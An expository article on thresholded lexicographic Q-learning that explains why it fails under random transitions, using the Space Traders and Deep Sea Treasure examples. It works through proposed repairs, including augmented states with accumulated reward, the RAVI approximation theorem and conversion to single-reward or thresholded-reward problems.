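# Proposed repairs for thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

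## What thresholded lexicographic Q-learning does and what needs repair

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) trains an agent that has several goals of unequal importance. The designer ranks the goals and sets a level that counts as enough for every goal except the last. The agent tries to bring the most important goal up to its level before it pursues the next one. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) uses a variant of TLQ to train a driving agent that puts safety ahead of traffic rules and comfort.

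Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most reinforcement learning uses a single number as the reward. A designer with several goals can combine them into one number by weighting each goal and adding the results, but weights are hard to choose when the goals come in different units. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) mentions money, time and carbon emissions. A threshold is often easier to state. For example, an agent might have to arrive within half an hour and, among the ways of doing that, choose the one that emits the least carbon.

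Ordinary Q-learning provably finds the best behaviour under fairly mild conditions, but TLQ, which extends it, has no such guarantee. Researchers have built small environments, one with only two decision points, in which TLQ usually settles on the wrong behaviour.

### Ordinary Q-learning

At each step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a next state *s′*, which may be partly random. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. This set-up is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent does not need to remember how it got there.

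Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

E stands for the average over chance, and max_b for the best action *b* in the next state. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best thing to do next. Q-learning turns the equation into an update. After every step the agent moves its old estimate a little way towards what it has just observed:

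Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The agent does not need the environment's probabilities, because many small updates approximate the average.

This works for two reasons. Returns are sums of rewards, so the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option at *s′* and cannot change which option is best. The Bellman equation is also a contraction when γ is below 1, meaning that applying its right-hand side to any two tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same table from any starting point. If the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the true values.

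### Ranking outcomes by thresholds

In a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), each action returns a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective. A policy's value is also a vector. One policy may do better on the first objective and worse on the second, so the designer has to supply a way of ranking policies.

TLQ uses the thresholded lexicographic order. Take K objectives in order of importance, with thresholds τ₁ to τ_(K−1) for all but the last. To compare two vectors *u* and *v*, first clip them: replace each entry u_i by min(u_i, τ_i), and do the same for *v*. Then go through the objectives from the most important down. The first one on which the clipped vectors differ decides the comparison. Formally, *u* beats *v* if there is an objective *i* such that

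min(u_j, τ_j) = min(v_j, τ_j) for every j < i, and min(u_i, τ_i) > min(v_i, τ_i)

The last objective has no threshold, so there the comparison uses the raw values.

For example, suppose the first of two objectives has a threshold of 10, and three options are worth (12, 3), (10, 5) and (7, 9). Clipping at 10 makes the first two options tie on the first objective, so the second objective decides between them and (10, 5) wins. The third option loses despite its 9 because 7 is below the threshold. If the threshold were 15, no option would reach it and (12, 3) would win.

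*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) adds a tie-break for two objectives. If two options are still tied after the second objective, the agent picks the one with the higher unclipped value on the first. This stops it from choosing a Pareto-dominated option, meaning one that another option beats on at least one objective and at least matches on the other.

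Clipping, like other non-linear ways of scoring a vector, breaks the additivity that ordinary Q-learning needs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the score penalises distance from a target of (3, 3). An agent that receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0) reaches the target, for a score of 0, but scoring the two rewards separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that, as a result, the best continuation for the whole episode can differ from the one that looks best when the agent scores the future alone, in which case the Bellman equation fails.

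### The algorithm step by step

TLQ goes back to 1998, when Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári extended Q-learning to vectors ranked by a fixed order in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their running example is Leibniz's ass, a donkey standing midway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may empty the other. As a compromise, they propose that the donkey eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. Food is the first objective, with the survival ration as its threshold, and stolen plates are the second.

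TLQ keeps a separate table Q_i for each objective. In the original version, the table for an objective with a threshold holds clipped values. After each step the agent updates it with

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α min( τ_i, r_i + γ max_b Q_i(s′, b) )

This is the ordinary update, except that it adds the clipping and *b* ranges only over the acceptable actions in the next state, those that the more important objectives leave open. Without this restriction, the second table's values would include rewards from futures that the first objective rules out. Gábor and colleagues warn that running Q-learning on each component over all actions makes this error.

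The agent starts with all the actions in the state and keeps those with the highest clipped value on the first objective. If any actions reach the threshold, it keeps all of them, because clipping makes their values equal. If none do, it keeps only the best action and any exact ties. The agent then filters the remaining actions by each later objective in the same way, until the last, where it chooses the action with the highest unclipped value.

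The rule is still in use. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that follow explicit norms, gives it in an equivalent form, as a threshold test with a fallback for states where no action passes. It calls the thresholded version more controversial than plain lexicographic selection because the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

Gábor and colleagues also sketched an argument for convergence, taking one objective at a time. The first table does not depend on the others, so it converges as in ordinary Q-learning. Because there are finitely many actions, the set of acceptable ones in each state eventually stops changing. Learning the second objective is then an ordinary problem with fewer actions, and the same reasoning applies to each later objective.

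However, this argument is about the clipped recursion, which differs from the problem the designer posed. Suppose the threshold is 4, and an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 8 or a state worth 0. Its average value is 4, which meets the threshold. But the table records the 8 as a 4, so the computed average is 2 and the action looks inadequate. Gábor and colleagues show that their recursion gives only a lower bound on the true clipped value, and they concede that it may lose optimal solutions. Li and Czarnecki say the resulting policies can be arbitrarily bad, even when some policy meets the threshold everywhere. They consider the method suitable only for problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

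The experiments in the 1998 paper did not test any of this. They used a related dynamic-programming algorithm instead of Q-learning and applied it to tic-tac-toe, with the result of the game as the first objective and a quick finish as the second.

Many later versions store unclipped values and apply the thresholds only when the agent chooses an action. This removes the averaging error in the example above but does not restore the Bellman equation, because the choice of action still depends on a threshold and affects every update.

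### Two meanings of "on average"

When outcomes depend on chance, a designer also has to decide when the thresholds apply. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual options. G is the return vector of an episode, and *u* is the user's utility, which here represents the thresholded ranking.

- Scalarised expected return (SER) is u(E[G]). Average the returns over many episodes first, then apply the thresholds to the averages.
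- Expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[u(G)]. Apply the thresholds to each episode's return, then average the results.

SER suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use and delay. ESR suits a patient who will go through a treatment once and so cares about that single outcome rather than the average. The two criteria always lead to the same best policy if utility is a weighted sum, but often lead to different ones if utility involves thresholds.

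In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, every episode starts with a reward of (1, 0) or (3, 0), with equal probability, and the agent then picks one of five actions. The threshold on the first objective is 4.4. Action C adds (2.5, 6), so an agent that always picks it ends with 3.5 or 5.5 on the first objective. The average is 4.5, so C meets the threshold under SER, and it is the best of the five actions to take every time.

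Under ESR, half of those episodes are failures. The ESR-optimal agent looks at the first reward before it acts. If that reward is 1, it takes the only action that can still bring the total above 4.4. If it is 3, every action meets the threshold, so the agent takes the one with the highest reward on the second objective. It meets the threshold in every episode but gives up an average of one unit on the second objective, for an average return of (4.6, 5).

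According to Vamplew and colleagues, most research on reinforcement learning with several objectives has aimed at SER, often implicitly. TLQ's most persistent problem also arises under SER.

### Space Traders

Vamplew and colleagues designed the Space Traders environment to expose that difficulty. A trader carries a shipment from its home planet, A, to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a direct route with a risk of pirates, a slower indirect route that is always safe, or an instant teleporter that fails more often than the pirates strike. A failure ends the episode. The first objective gives a reward of 1 when the trader gets home and 0 otherwise. The second gives a negative reward for the time taken.

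| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time reward on success | Time reward on failure | Mean time reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1.0 | −12 | – | −12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | −6 | −1 | −5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.0 | −10 | – | −10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | −8 | −7 | −7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trader chooses one of three routes on each of two legs, which gives nine deterministic policies. Two letters identify each policy. For example, DI means taking the direct route out and the indirect route home. The trader wants at least an 88% chance of completing the trip and, among the policies that meet this threshold, the one with the shortest mean time.

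| Policy | Mean success | Mean time reward | Reaches 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.0 | −22 | Yes |
| ID | 0.9 | −19.9 | Yes |
| IT | 0.85 | −12 | No |
| DI | 0.9 | −14.5 | Yes |
| DD | 0.81 | −12.61 | No |
| DT | 0.765 | −5.5 | No |
| TI | 0.85 | −8.5 | No |
| TD | 0.765 | −6.715 | No |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | No |

The second leg counts only if the first succeeds. For DI, the mean time reward is −5.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14.5.

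Of the three policies that reach the threshold, DI is the fastest, so it is the best deterministic policy under SER. ESR would select II, because each trip either succeeds or fails and only II succeeds on every trip. SER fits this task better, since a required probability of success applies to many trips rather than to one.

Maximising a weighted sum of the two objectives would never lead to DI. A trader that followed II on a third of its trips and TI on the rest would average 0.9 on success and −13 on time, which beats DI, so for any weights either II or TI scores higher than DI. DI is therefore the best policy only if the trader may not randomise. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) considers only deterministic policies, on the ground that some applications accept nothing else.

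In most training runs, TLQ ends up with ID. ID has the same 0.9 chance of success as DI but takes 5.4 units longer, so DI Pareto-dominates it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported that methods like TLQ can converge to a dominated policy when transitions are random.

The error arises at planet B. With accurate estimates, the agent's options there are indirect at (1, −10), direct at (0.9, −7.9) and teleport at (0.85, 0). Teleporting misses the threshold of 0.88. The other two meet it, and the agent picks direct because it is faster. It makes this choice however it reached B, so at planet A it is effectively choosing among ID, DD and TD. Of these, only ID reaches 0.88.

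To find DI, the agent would have to base its choice at B on the risk it took to get there. A direct outward flight fails on a tenth of trips, so the return leg must succeed at a rate of at least 0.88 / 0.9, or about 0.978, for the whole policy to reach 0.88. Only the indirect route meets that requirement, but the agent applies a threshold of 0.88 to the return leg.

Giving the agent a record of its rewards does not help here, because any agent at B has a success reward of zero so far, whether or not it took a risk. The time used differs by route, but it adds the same amount to all three options and has no bearing on the success threshold. The risk shows up in other episodes, the ones that ended before B. As Ding and colleagues explain, choosing correctly on one path requires knowing the returns and probabilities of all the other paths the policy might have taken. Q-learning, however, assumes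 that information about the current state is enough.

### The four faults

Researchers have proposed repairs for four faults. One is this local choice under random transitions, and the other three can occur even in deterministic environments.

Basic TLQ ignores past reward. Vamplew and colleagues show this on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches, with a limit they set at 16 steps. A submarine that has used 13 steps and sits directly above a treasure worth 50 should move down and finish in 14. But the agent compares only the six steps remaining to a treasure worth 124 with the limit, so it continues to that treasure and finishes in 19. These totals over the limit feed back into the estimates for earlier states, and the agent eventually learns to collect one of the small treasures near the shore instead. Adding the accumulated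 reward to the agent's estimates fixes this case.

The agent may also never reach its goal. Tercan and Prabhu show this in a maze where the main objective gives a reward only at the exit and the secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. Depending on the discount factor, the agent either ignores the bad tiles or has no reason to head for the exit.

The last fault is sensitivity to small errors at the threshold. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that prefers the wrong action because of an error of size ε loses at most ε. A threshold removes that limit. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose true values are (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). Utility equals the second entry if the first exceeds the threshold, and the second entry minus 100 if it does not. Their paper prints the threshold as 0.88, which both actions exceed, but the utilities they report require a threshold between 8.5 and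 9, presumably 8.8. The first action is then worth 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the first entry of the second action by 0.5, it estimates the action's value as (9, 6) and its utility as 6, so it chooses that action and loses 99 in utility.

Space Traders leaves little room for such errors. At planet B, the direct route lies 0.02 above the threshold and the teleporter 0.03 below it, so a run of good or bad luck during training can push either estimate across the threshold. Vamplew and colleagues observed both kinds of crossing. If the estimate for a good action drops below the threshold late in training, when the agent seldom explores, it may not try that action often enough to correct the estimate before training ends. Ding and colleagues add that frequent changes in the preferred action disturb the estimates at earlier states, which become averages of very different outcomes.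 They expect neural networks to make the problem worse by adding approximation error to the randomness of the environment.

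## Conditioning on the reward received so far

The oldest repair gives the agent a running total of the rewards it has received in the episode for each objective. The agent adds these totals to its estimates of future reward before applying the thresholds. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent then accounts for the steps it has already used and moves down to the nearer treasure.

This running total is the accumulated reward, and the augmented state combines it with the environment's state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, credit the term to Peter Geibel. His *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006) discusses a robot that must collect as many items as possible without running out of energy. Practitioners already included the battery level in the state description, and Geibel treated other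 limited costs the same way.

Geibel's version divides the possible costs into intervals and runs ordinary Q-learning on the main reward, with a penalty whenever the accumulated cost exceeds the limit. This works for a maximum cost but not for a required minimum gain, because the total starts at zero, below the minimum, and the agent would incur the penalty before it had done anything. Later versions avoid this by testing the projected total for the episode instead of the total so far.

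### The algorithm line by line

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the algorithm that handles discounting correctly. With the thresholded lexicographic order as the ranking rule, it works as follows.

1. Create a table Q_i for each objective, with an entry for every pair of augmented state and action.
2. At the start of an episode, set the accumulated reward P to a vector of zeros and the step count t to 0. Observe the starting state s and form the augmented state (s, P, γ^t).
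3. Take an action a, then observe the reward vector r and the next state s′.
4. Add the discounted reward to the total: P ← P + γ^t r.
5. Form the next augmented state, z′ = (s′, P, γ^(t+1)).
6. For every available action b, project the return of the whole episode: V(b) = P + γ^(t+1) Q(z′, b).
7. Rank the actions by applying the thresholds to V(b), and call the best one b*.
8. Choose the next action, which is usually b* but sometimes another one for the sake of exploration.
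9. Update the entry for the previous augmented state z and action a: Q(z, a) ← (1 − α) Q(z, a) + α [ r + γ Q(z′, b*) ].
10. Increase t by one and return to step 3, until the episode ends.

The published version also passes part of each correction back to entries that the agent visited earlier in the episode, which speeds up learning.

The tables still hold only future rewards, without clipping. In step 6 the agent adds the reward received so far to these estimates, so that the thresholds apply to the whole episode. That reward is also part of the tables' index, which lets the agent learn different continuations from the same state. If it were not, an agent that plays safe after a bad start and takes risks after a good one would average the two futures in a single entry.

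In a fully deterministic environment, a fixed deterministic policy always reaches a given state with the same total reward P. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the index can then omit P, although the agent must still add P in step 6. If the only non-zero rewards come at the end of an episode, P is zero at every decision and the agent can ignore it altogether.

The index includes γ^t because discounting makes the same future reward worth less later in the episode. Suppose the threshold is 10, the accumulated reward is 8, and one action would bring a further 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the projected total after two steps is 8 + 0.81 × 3 = 10.43, which meets the threshold. After five steps it is 8 + 0.59 × 3 = 9.77, which does not. The right action may therefore differ even though the state and accumulated reward are the same, and an agent that cannot distinguish these cases may never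 settle on a stable policy.

Geibel included elapsed time for discounted problems in 2006, although Vamplew and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that, to their knowledge, earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning had not identified this need. Their algorithm stores γ^t rather than t because t can grow without limit, while γ^t stays between 0 and 1. Without discounting, there is no need to record time for this reason, but the agent may still need to know how many steps remain if episodes have a fixed length.

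### Actual or expected reward

Under ESR, each episode has to meet the thresholds, so the agent accumulates the rewards it actually received. Doing this under SER can lead to poor decisions when rewards are random.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 4.4, an agent that tracks actual rewards adapts its choice to the random opening reward, which is right under ESR. Under SER, it should ignore that reward and always take action C.

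Vamplew and colleagues achieve this by accumulating expected rewards. The agent estimates the average immediate reward of each action in each state and adds those averages to P instead of the rewards it received. The opening move has an average of (2, 0), so P is always (2, 0) when the agent makes its choice. Action C adds (2.5, 6), for a projection of (4.5, 6). Of the other four actions, two fall short of the threshold and two do worse on the second objective, so the agent always picks C.

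This worked in 19 of 20 training runs. In the other run, the opening rewards averaged only 1.891, so the projection for C was about 4.391, just under the threshold. Accumulating expected rewards therefore does not remove the sensitivity to small errors.

### What the augmented state guarantees

Under ESR, the augmented state restores the Markov property. If two episodes reach the same state at the same time with the same accumulated reward, any plan for the remaining steps gives both the same distribution of final returns. The agent can therefore act optimally without any other record of the past. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) prove in *AETDICE* that the ESR problem on augmented states is equivalent to an ordinary problem with a single reward. The next section explains this conversion.

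This result applies to the problem, not to the algorithm above, which stores average future returns and applies the thresholds to those averages. In the earlier example, the threshold is 4 and an action leads to 8 or 0 with equal chance. Without clipping, the table correctly records an average of 4, so the action passes, but half the episodes fail. Keeping track of past rewards cannot help, because the randomness comes after the action is chosen.

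Vamplew and colleagues (2024) call this value function interference and demonstrate it with a single choice between two actions. The utility is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and its utility is 9 either way. The other always returns (8, −3, −3), for a utility of 7. But the first action's average return is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so an agent that evaluates actions by their average returns prefers the second. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of settings. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action.

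To optimise ESR in general, an agent has to average the utilities of complete episodes. The algorithm above gets the 4.4 example right because the only random event has already happened by the time the agent chooses.

Under SER with random transitions, the augmented state does not repair TLQ. In Space Traders, using expected instead of actual rewards makes no difference, because the success total at planet B is still zero on every route.

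Kim and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that under SER the contribution of any one action depends on the policy's overall expected return. In their two-step example, the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, for a utility of log 25. Either action alone gives log 9, and a third action gives log 16. An agent that compares the actions one at a time would choose the third instead of the better mixture.

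### An approximation theorem and its conditions

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove how close an algorithm can come to the best ESR policy. They start from a version of the Bellman equation for augmented states. Let T be the length of an episode, k the number of steps remaining, R(s, a) the reward vector and W the utility of a final total. Then

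V(s, P, 0) = W(P)

V(s, P, k) = max_a E[ V(s′, P + γ^(T−k) R(s, a), k − 1) ]

The method applies the utility only at the end of the episode, when the total reward is known, and then averages over chance outcomes. This avoids value function interference.

The equation also shows why the best choice can depend on the reward already received. Suppose the utility is the product of two totals, and the agent can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If both totals start at zero, the first option is better, since its product is 1 and the second's is 0. But if the agent has already accumulated (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second option is better.

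Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of a small number α after every step, because P can take a huge number of values. It then fills in a table of values, working backwards from the end of the episode. For any permitted error ε, a small enough α yields a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best possible. In the theorem, α = δ/(Td), where d is the number of objectives and δ depends on ε and on how smooth the utility is. The running time is of order |S|² |A| (dT²/δ)^d, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

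The guarantee has several conditions:

- The utility must be uniformly continuous. For every ε there must be a distance δ such that any two totals closer than δ differ in utility by less than ε.
- Rewards must be bounded and must not be random, although transitions may be.
- Episodes must have a finite length. A discounted task without an end can qualify if the designer cuts it off once later rewards hardly matter.
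- The algorithm must know the transition probabilities and rewards. A companion algorithm learns them by exploring and has a similar guarantee that holds with high probability, but it needs the best achievable utility as an input.

The number of objectives must also be small in practice, since it appears as an exponent in the running time.

A hard threshold violates the continuity condition. Suppose the threshold is 10 and missing it lowers utility by 100. Totals of 10 and 9.999 differ in utility by 100, and the difference stays at 100 however close the lower total gets to 10, so no δ satisfies the condition for any ε below 100. Peng and colleagues think that a worst-case guarantee probably requires some smoothness.

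Rounding can make the algorithm treat a success as a failure. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the agent receives 0.4 at each of three steps. The algorithm rounds the total down to 0 after each step, so it records 0 when the true total is 1.2, which is above the threshold.

The equation itself, however, does not depend on continuity. If all rewards are whole numbers, as in Deep Sea Treasure, and there is no discounting, the totals are whole numbers too, and a table can store them without rounding. Working backwards then gives the exact ESR-optimal policy even for a hard threshold, if the model is known and the table is small enough to compute.

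A designer could also replace the sudden drop with a steep slope. If the penalty of 100 builds up over 0.1 units of reward, the utility changes by up to 1,000 per unit. The theorem then applies, but δ has to be a thousand times smaller than for a utility with a slope of 1. With two objectives, this multiplies the bound on the running time by a million.

Peng and colleagues tested a penalty with a gentler slope in a 15 × 15 grid where an agent collects resources and takes damage from enemies. Damage up to 2 carries no penalty, and beyond that the penalty is the cube of the excess. RAVI scored 3.4 on average. The best of four other methods, a form of Q-learning that also takes accumulated reward into account, scored 1.4.

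*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a neural-network method under a stricter condition. The network predicts the whole distribution of future returns. The agent adds its accumulated reward to each possible return, applies the utility and then takes the average. The proof requires γK to be below 1, where γ is the discount factor and K is the most the utility can change per unit of return. A hard threshold fails this condition because it has no finite K. The steep slope above has a K of about 1,000, so it also fails unless γ is below 0.001.

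### The cost in states

In Space Traders, the trader makes a choice in two states. The trader can arrive at planet B having spent 12, 6 or 0 units of time, so conditioning on accumulated reward splits B into three states, making four decision states in total. In larger problems the number of states grows much faster.

For one accumulated cost divided into N intervals, Geibel counts |X|N augmented states, where |X| is the number of original states. If the agent also has to record the time, in episodes of up to T steps, the count becomes |X|NT. Each further objective multiplies the count by its own number of intervals. The table below applies this to a grid of 25 cells with four actions, episodes of 20 steps and ten intervals per accumulated reward.

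| What the agent distinguishes | States | Table entries per objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 25 | 100 |
| Cell and one accumulated reward | 250 | 1,000 |
| Cell and two accumulated rewards | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Cell, two accumulated rewards and time step | 50,000 | 200,000 |

These are upper limits, since many combinations may never occur. TLQ can also leave out the accumulated reward for the last objective, because that objective has no threshold and so its past rewards add the same amount to every option.

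Peng and colleagues' theorem requires far more than ten intervals. If the same grid has two objectives with rewards between 0 and 1, a permitted error of 0.1 and a utility whose slope is at most 1, the theorem sets α at 0.1/(20 × 2) = 0.0025. Each objective's accumulated reward can reach 20, so it has about 8,000 possible levels, and the two together have about 64 million combinations for every cell and time step. Peng and colleagues used an α of 1 in their main experiments. They also ran the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, which was about 560 times faster than their implementation on an ordinary processor.

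A larger table also slows learning, because the agent has to gather experience for each entry. Geibel compared four methods, including one based on the clipped recursion of Gábor and colleagues, on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. The augmented state gave the worst results. Geibel blamed the much larger state space and the errors from dividing costs into intervals, and reported that trying several learning strategies did not help.

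### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needs rewards only while it learns. Once training ends, its fixed policy chooses actions from the state alone, so the designer can remove any equipment that measured the reward. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on accumulated reward must keep receiving rewards after it stops learning, because it has to keep its total up to date.

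This is not a problem in a video game or in online trading, where the same reward signal remains available, but it can be for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle fluids may use thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers to measure the reward. Installing these sensors wherever the robot works could be too expensive, and if one failed, the agent could not follow its policy. If an agent was trained in simulation, its rewards may have depended on internal variables that no one can measure in the real world.

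Vamplew and Foale use a small example to show why an agent may need to condition on the reward received so far. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between two actions, one worth (4, 0) and the other (0, 4). The utility is the smaller of the two totals, and the criterion is ESR. An agent that knows the first reward picks the action that balances it, so every episode ends with (4, 4) and a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the state picks wrongly half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which has a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

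One way to do without real rewards is to train a reward model, which predicts the reward from the observed state, action and next state. The true rewards are available during training, so the model can learn from them directly. This is easier than inferring the reward from human preferences or demonstrations, as developers have to do in many other uses of reward models. Under SER with random rewards, the agent already estimates average rewards to accumulate them, and it can keep using those estimates after deployment.

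Under ESR, replacing the actual rewards with the model's predictions after training can make the policy much worse. In the example, the model learns to predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent faces an accumulated reward that never occurred in training. Even if the agent generalises sensibly, it no longer has the information it needs, and its average utility drops from 4 to 2.

Vamplew and Foale extend the example with another opening action, after which the agent can reach a guaranteed total of (3, 3). When real rewards are available, this option is worse than the original route, which yields 4. Without them, the original route yields only 2 and the new option is best, so the policy that was best in training is the wrong one to deploy.

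Vamplew and Foale propose that if rewards will be unavailable later, the designer should first train a reward model on the true rewards and then train the agent on the model's predictions. In the example, the agent would calculate that the original route leads to (6, 2) or (2, 6), for a utility of 2, and would choose the safe route, which has a utility of 3. Vamplew and Foale support the proposal with this example and report no experiments.

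The remedy can still fail, because an average reward omits the variation that matters under ESR. Suppose the original route also had a final action with reward (2, 2). An agent trained on the model's predictions would expect a total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4, but would actually end with (6, 2) or (2, 6) and a utility of 2. It would have done better on the safe route. This problem does not arise if the observed transition fully determines the reward, because an accurate model then predicts the actual reward.

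Vamplew and Foale also suggest borrowing from research on agents that have extra information only during training. Here, that information would be the accumulated reward. One approach trains a policy that takes the extra information as input, then uses that policy to train another that doesn't. Another learns values with the extra information and uses them to train a policy that works without it. Vamplew and Foale leave adapting either approach to future research.

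## Rewriting the task as an ordinary or a constrained decision problem

Once the state includes the accumulated reward, a designer can remove the thresholded comparison from the algorithm. The agent gets no reward until the episode ends, when it receives a single number that scores the whole episode. This turns the task into one that ordinary Q-learning can solve, and Kim and colleagues' equivalence result for ESR uses this idea. For SER, the designer can keep the objectives separate and turn the thresholds into constraints on average returns.

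### A single reward at the end

Tercan and Prabhu work out the single-reward version for a driver who travels from city to city until reaching one of several possible destinations. The driver's company pays the tolls up to a budget B, so the driver gains nothing by spending less than B. Within the budget, the driver wants the most pleasant destination. The converted task has these parts:

- The state is a pair (s, c), where s is the current city and c is the money left. The driver starts with c = B.
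- The actions stay the same. A road with toll h reduces c by h.
- The reward is 0 until the driver reaches a destination. It is then the pleasure p of that destination if c ≥ 0, and λc if c is negative.

The penalty weight λ and the pleasure of every destination are positive. With a budget of 10 and λ = 1, a trip that costs 8 and ends in a city worth 4 earns 4, while a trip that costs 13 earns −3 wherever it ends.

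To show that the new reward ranks trips in the same order as the original task, Tercan and Prabhu consider three cases.

1. Both trips stay within the budget. Their rewards equal their pleasures, so the more pleasant trip wins.
2. Only one trip stays within the budget. Its reward is positive and the other's is negative, so it wins.
3. Both trips exceed the budget. Their rewards are −λ times the overspend, so the trip that overspends less wins.

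The printed proof has some of the toll inequalities backwards, but the argument holds once they are reversed. The proof also overlooks a tie. If two trips both cost 13, the original order ranks them by pleasure, but the converted task gives both −3. Adding a very small multiple of the pleasure to the penalised reward would fix this.

If the driver also enjoys cities along the way, the state can include the pleasure so far, but this makes the table larger. Tercan and Prabhu also offer a version that keeps the table smaller. It gives the pleasure at each city as a reward and, if the trip ends over budget, subtracts a constant C larger than any possible total pleasure. They leave the proof to the reader, but the version needs an extra condition to be correct. With λ = 1, a trip that collects 20 units of pleasure on the way and overspends by 3 scores 20 − 3 − C = 17 − C. A trip that collects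 1 and overspends by 1 scores 1 − 1 − C = −C, which is lower, although this trip ranks higher in the original order. If tolls are in whole dollars, making λ larger than the greatest possible total pleasure fixes the error.

The converted task is an ordinary decision problem, so the usual convergence proofs apply under the usual conditions. The remaining budget must take finitely many values for a table to hold them. The proof of the ranking also uses undiscounted sums of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a destination worth 10 that takes ten steps to reach counts for 3.87 at the start, less than a destination worth 4 that takes one step.

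Convergence can also be slow. Until the agent learns to stay within the budget, it is penalized at every destination it reaches but not for driving on. Tercan and Prabhu warn that the agent may get stuck avoiding destinations and need a good exploration strategy to discover that some bring a positive reward.

### Ranking trips does not rank gambles

The three-case proof compares individual trips. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one trip, so ranking the trips also ranks the policies. When outcomes are random, the same policy can produce different trips, and the agent compares policies by their average rewards. Those averages depend on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their order.

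Suppose the budget is 10. Policy A spends 0 or 19 with equal chance and brings a pleasure of 10 either way. Policy B always spends 10 and brings a pleasure of 4. Policy A spends 9.5 on average, which is within the budget, so SER prefers it. In the converted task, B is worth 4 and A is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × λ × (10 − 19) = 5 − 4.5λ

This is 0.5 at λ = 1, so the agent chooses B, and 4.55 at λ = 0.1, so the agent chooses A. The proof holds for both weights because both rank every pair of individual trips correctly.

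A small λ does not work in every case. For example, a third policy C could spend 0 or 40 with equal chance for a pleasure of 20. Its average spending is 20, so it fails under SER, but its value in the converted task is 10 − 15λ. C has the highest value when λ is below 0.4 and B when λ is above 0.4, so no penalty weight makes A the best of the three.

The same thing happens in Space Traders. Every failed trip misses the threshold of 0.88 by the same amount, so a successful trip earns its time reward and a failed one receives a fixed penalty w. DI beats II only if w is below 76 and beats TI only if w is above 118, so no value of w selects DI. A weighted sum of the two objectives never selects it either.

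The conversion maximises the expected value of a utility that equals the pleasure within the budget and a penalty outside it. If that utility describes what the designer wants from each episode, the conversion is exact for ESR. But a ranking of trips does not determine the utility, so the designer has to choose λ by deciding which gambles are acceptable.

This choice does not arise when the only goal is for an episode to reach a target. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) describes a conversion for robot soccer, where winning matters far more than the final score. The state contains the situation on the pitch, the time left and the goal difference. The only reward, given at the end, is +1 for reaching the target or −1 for missing it. With only these two outcomes, maximising the average reward is the same as maximising the probability of success.

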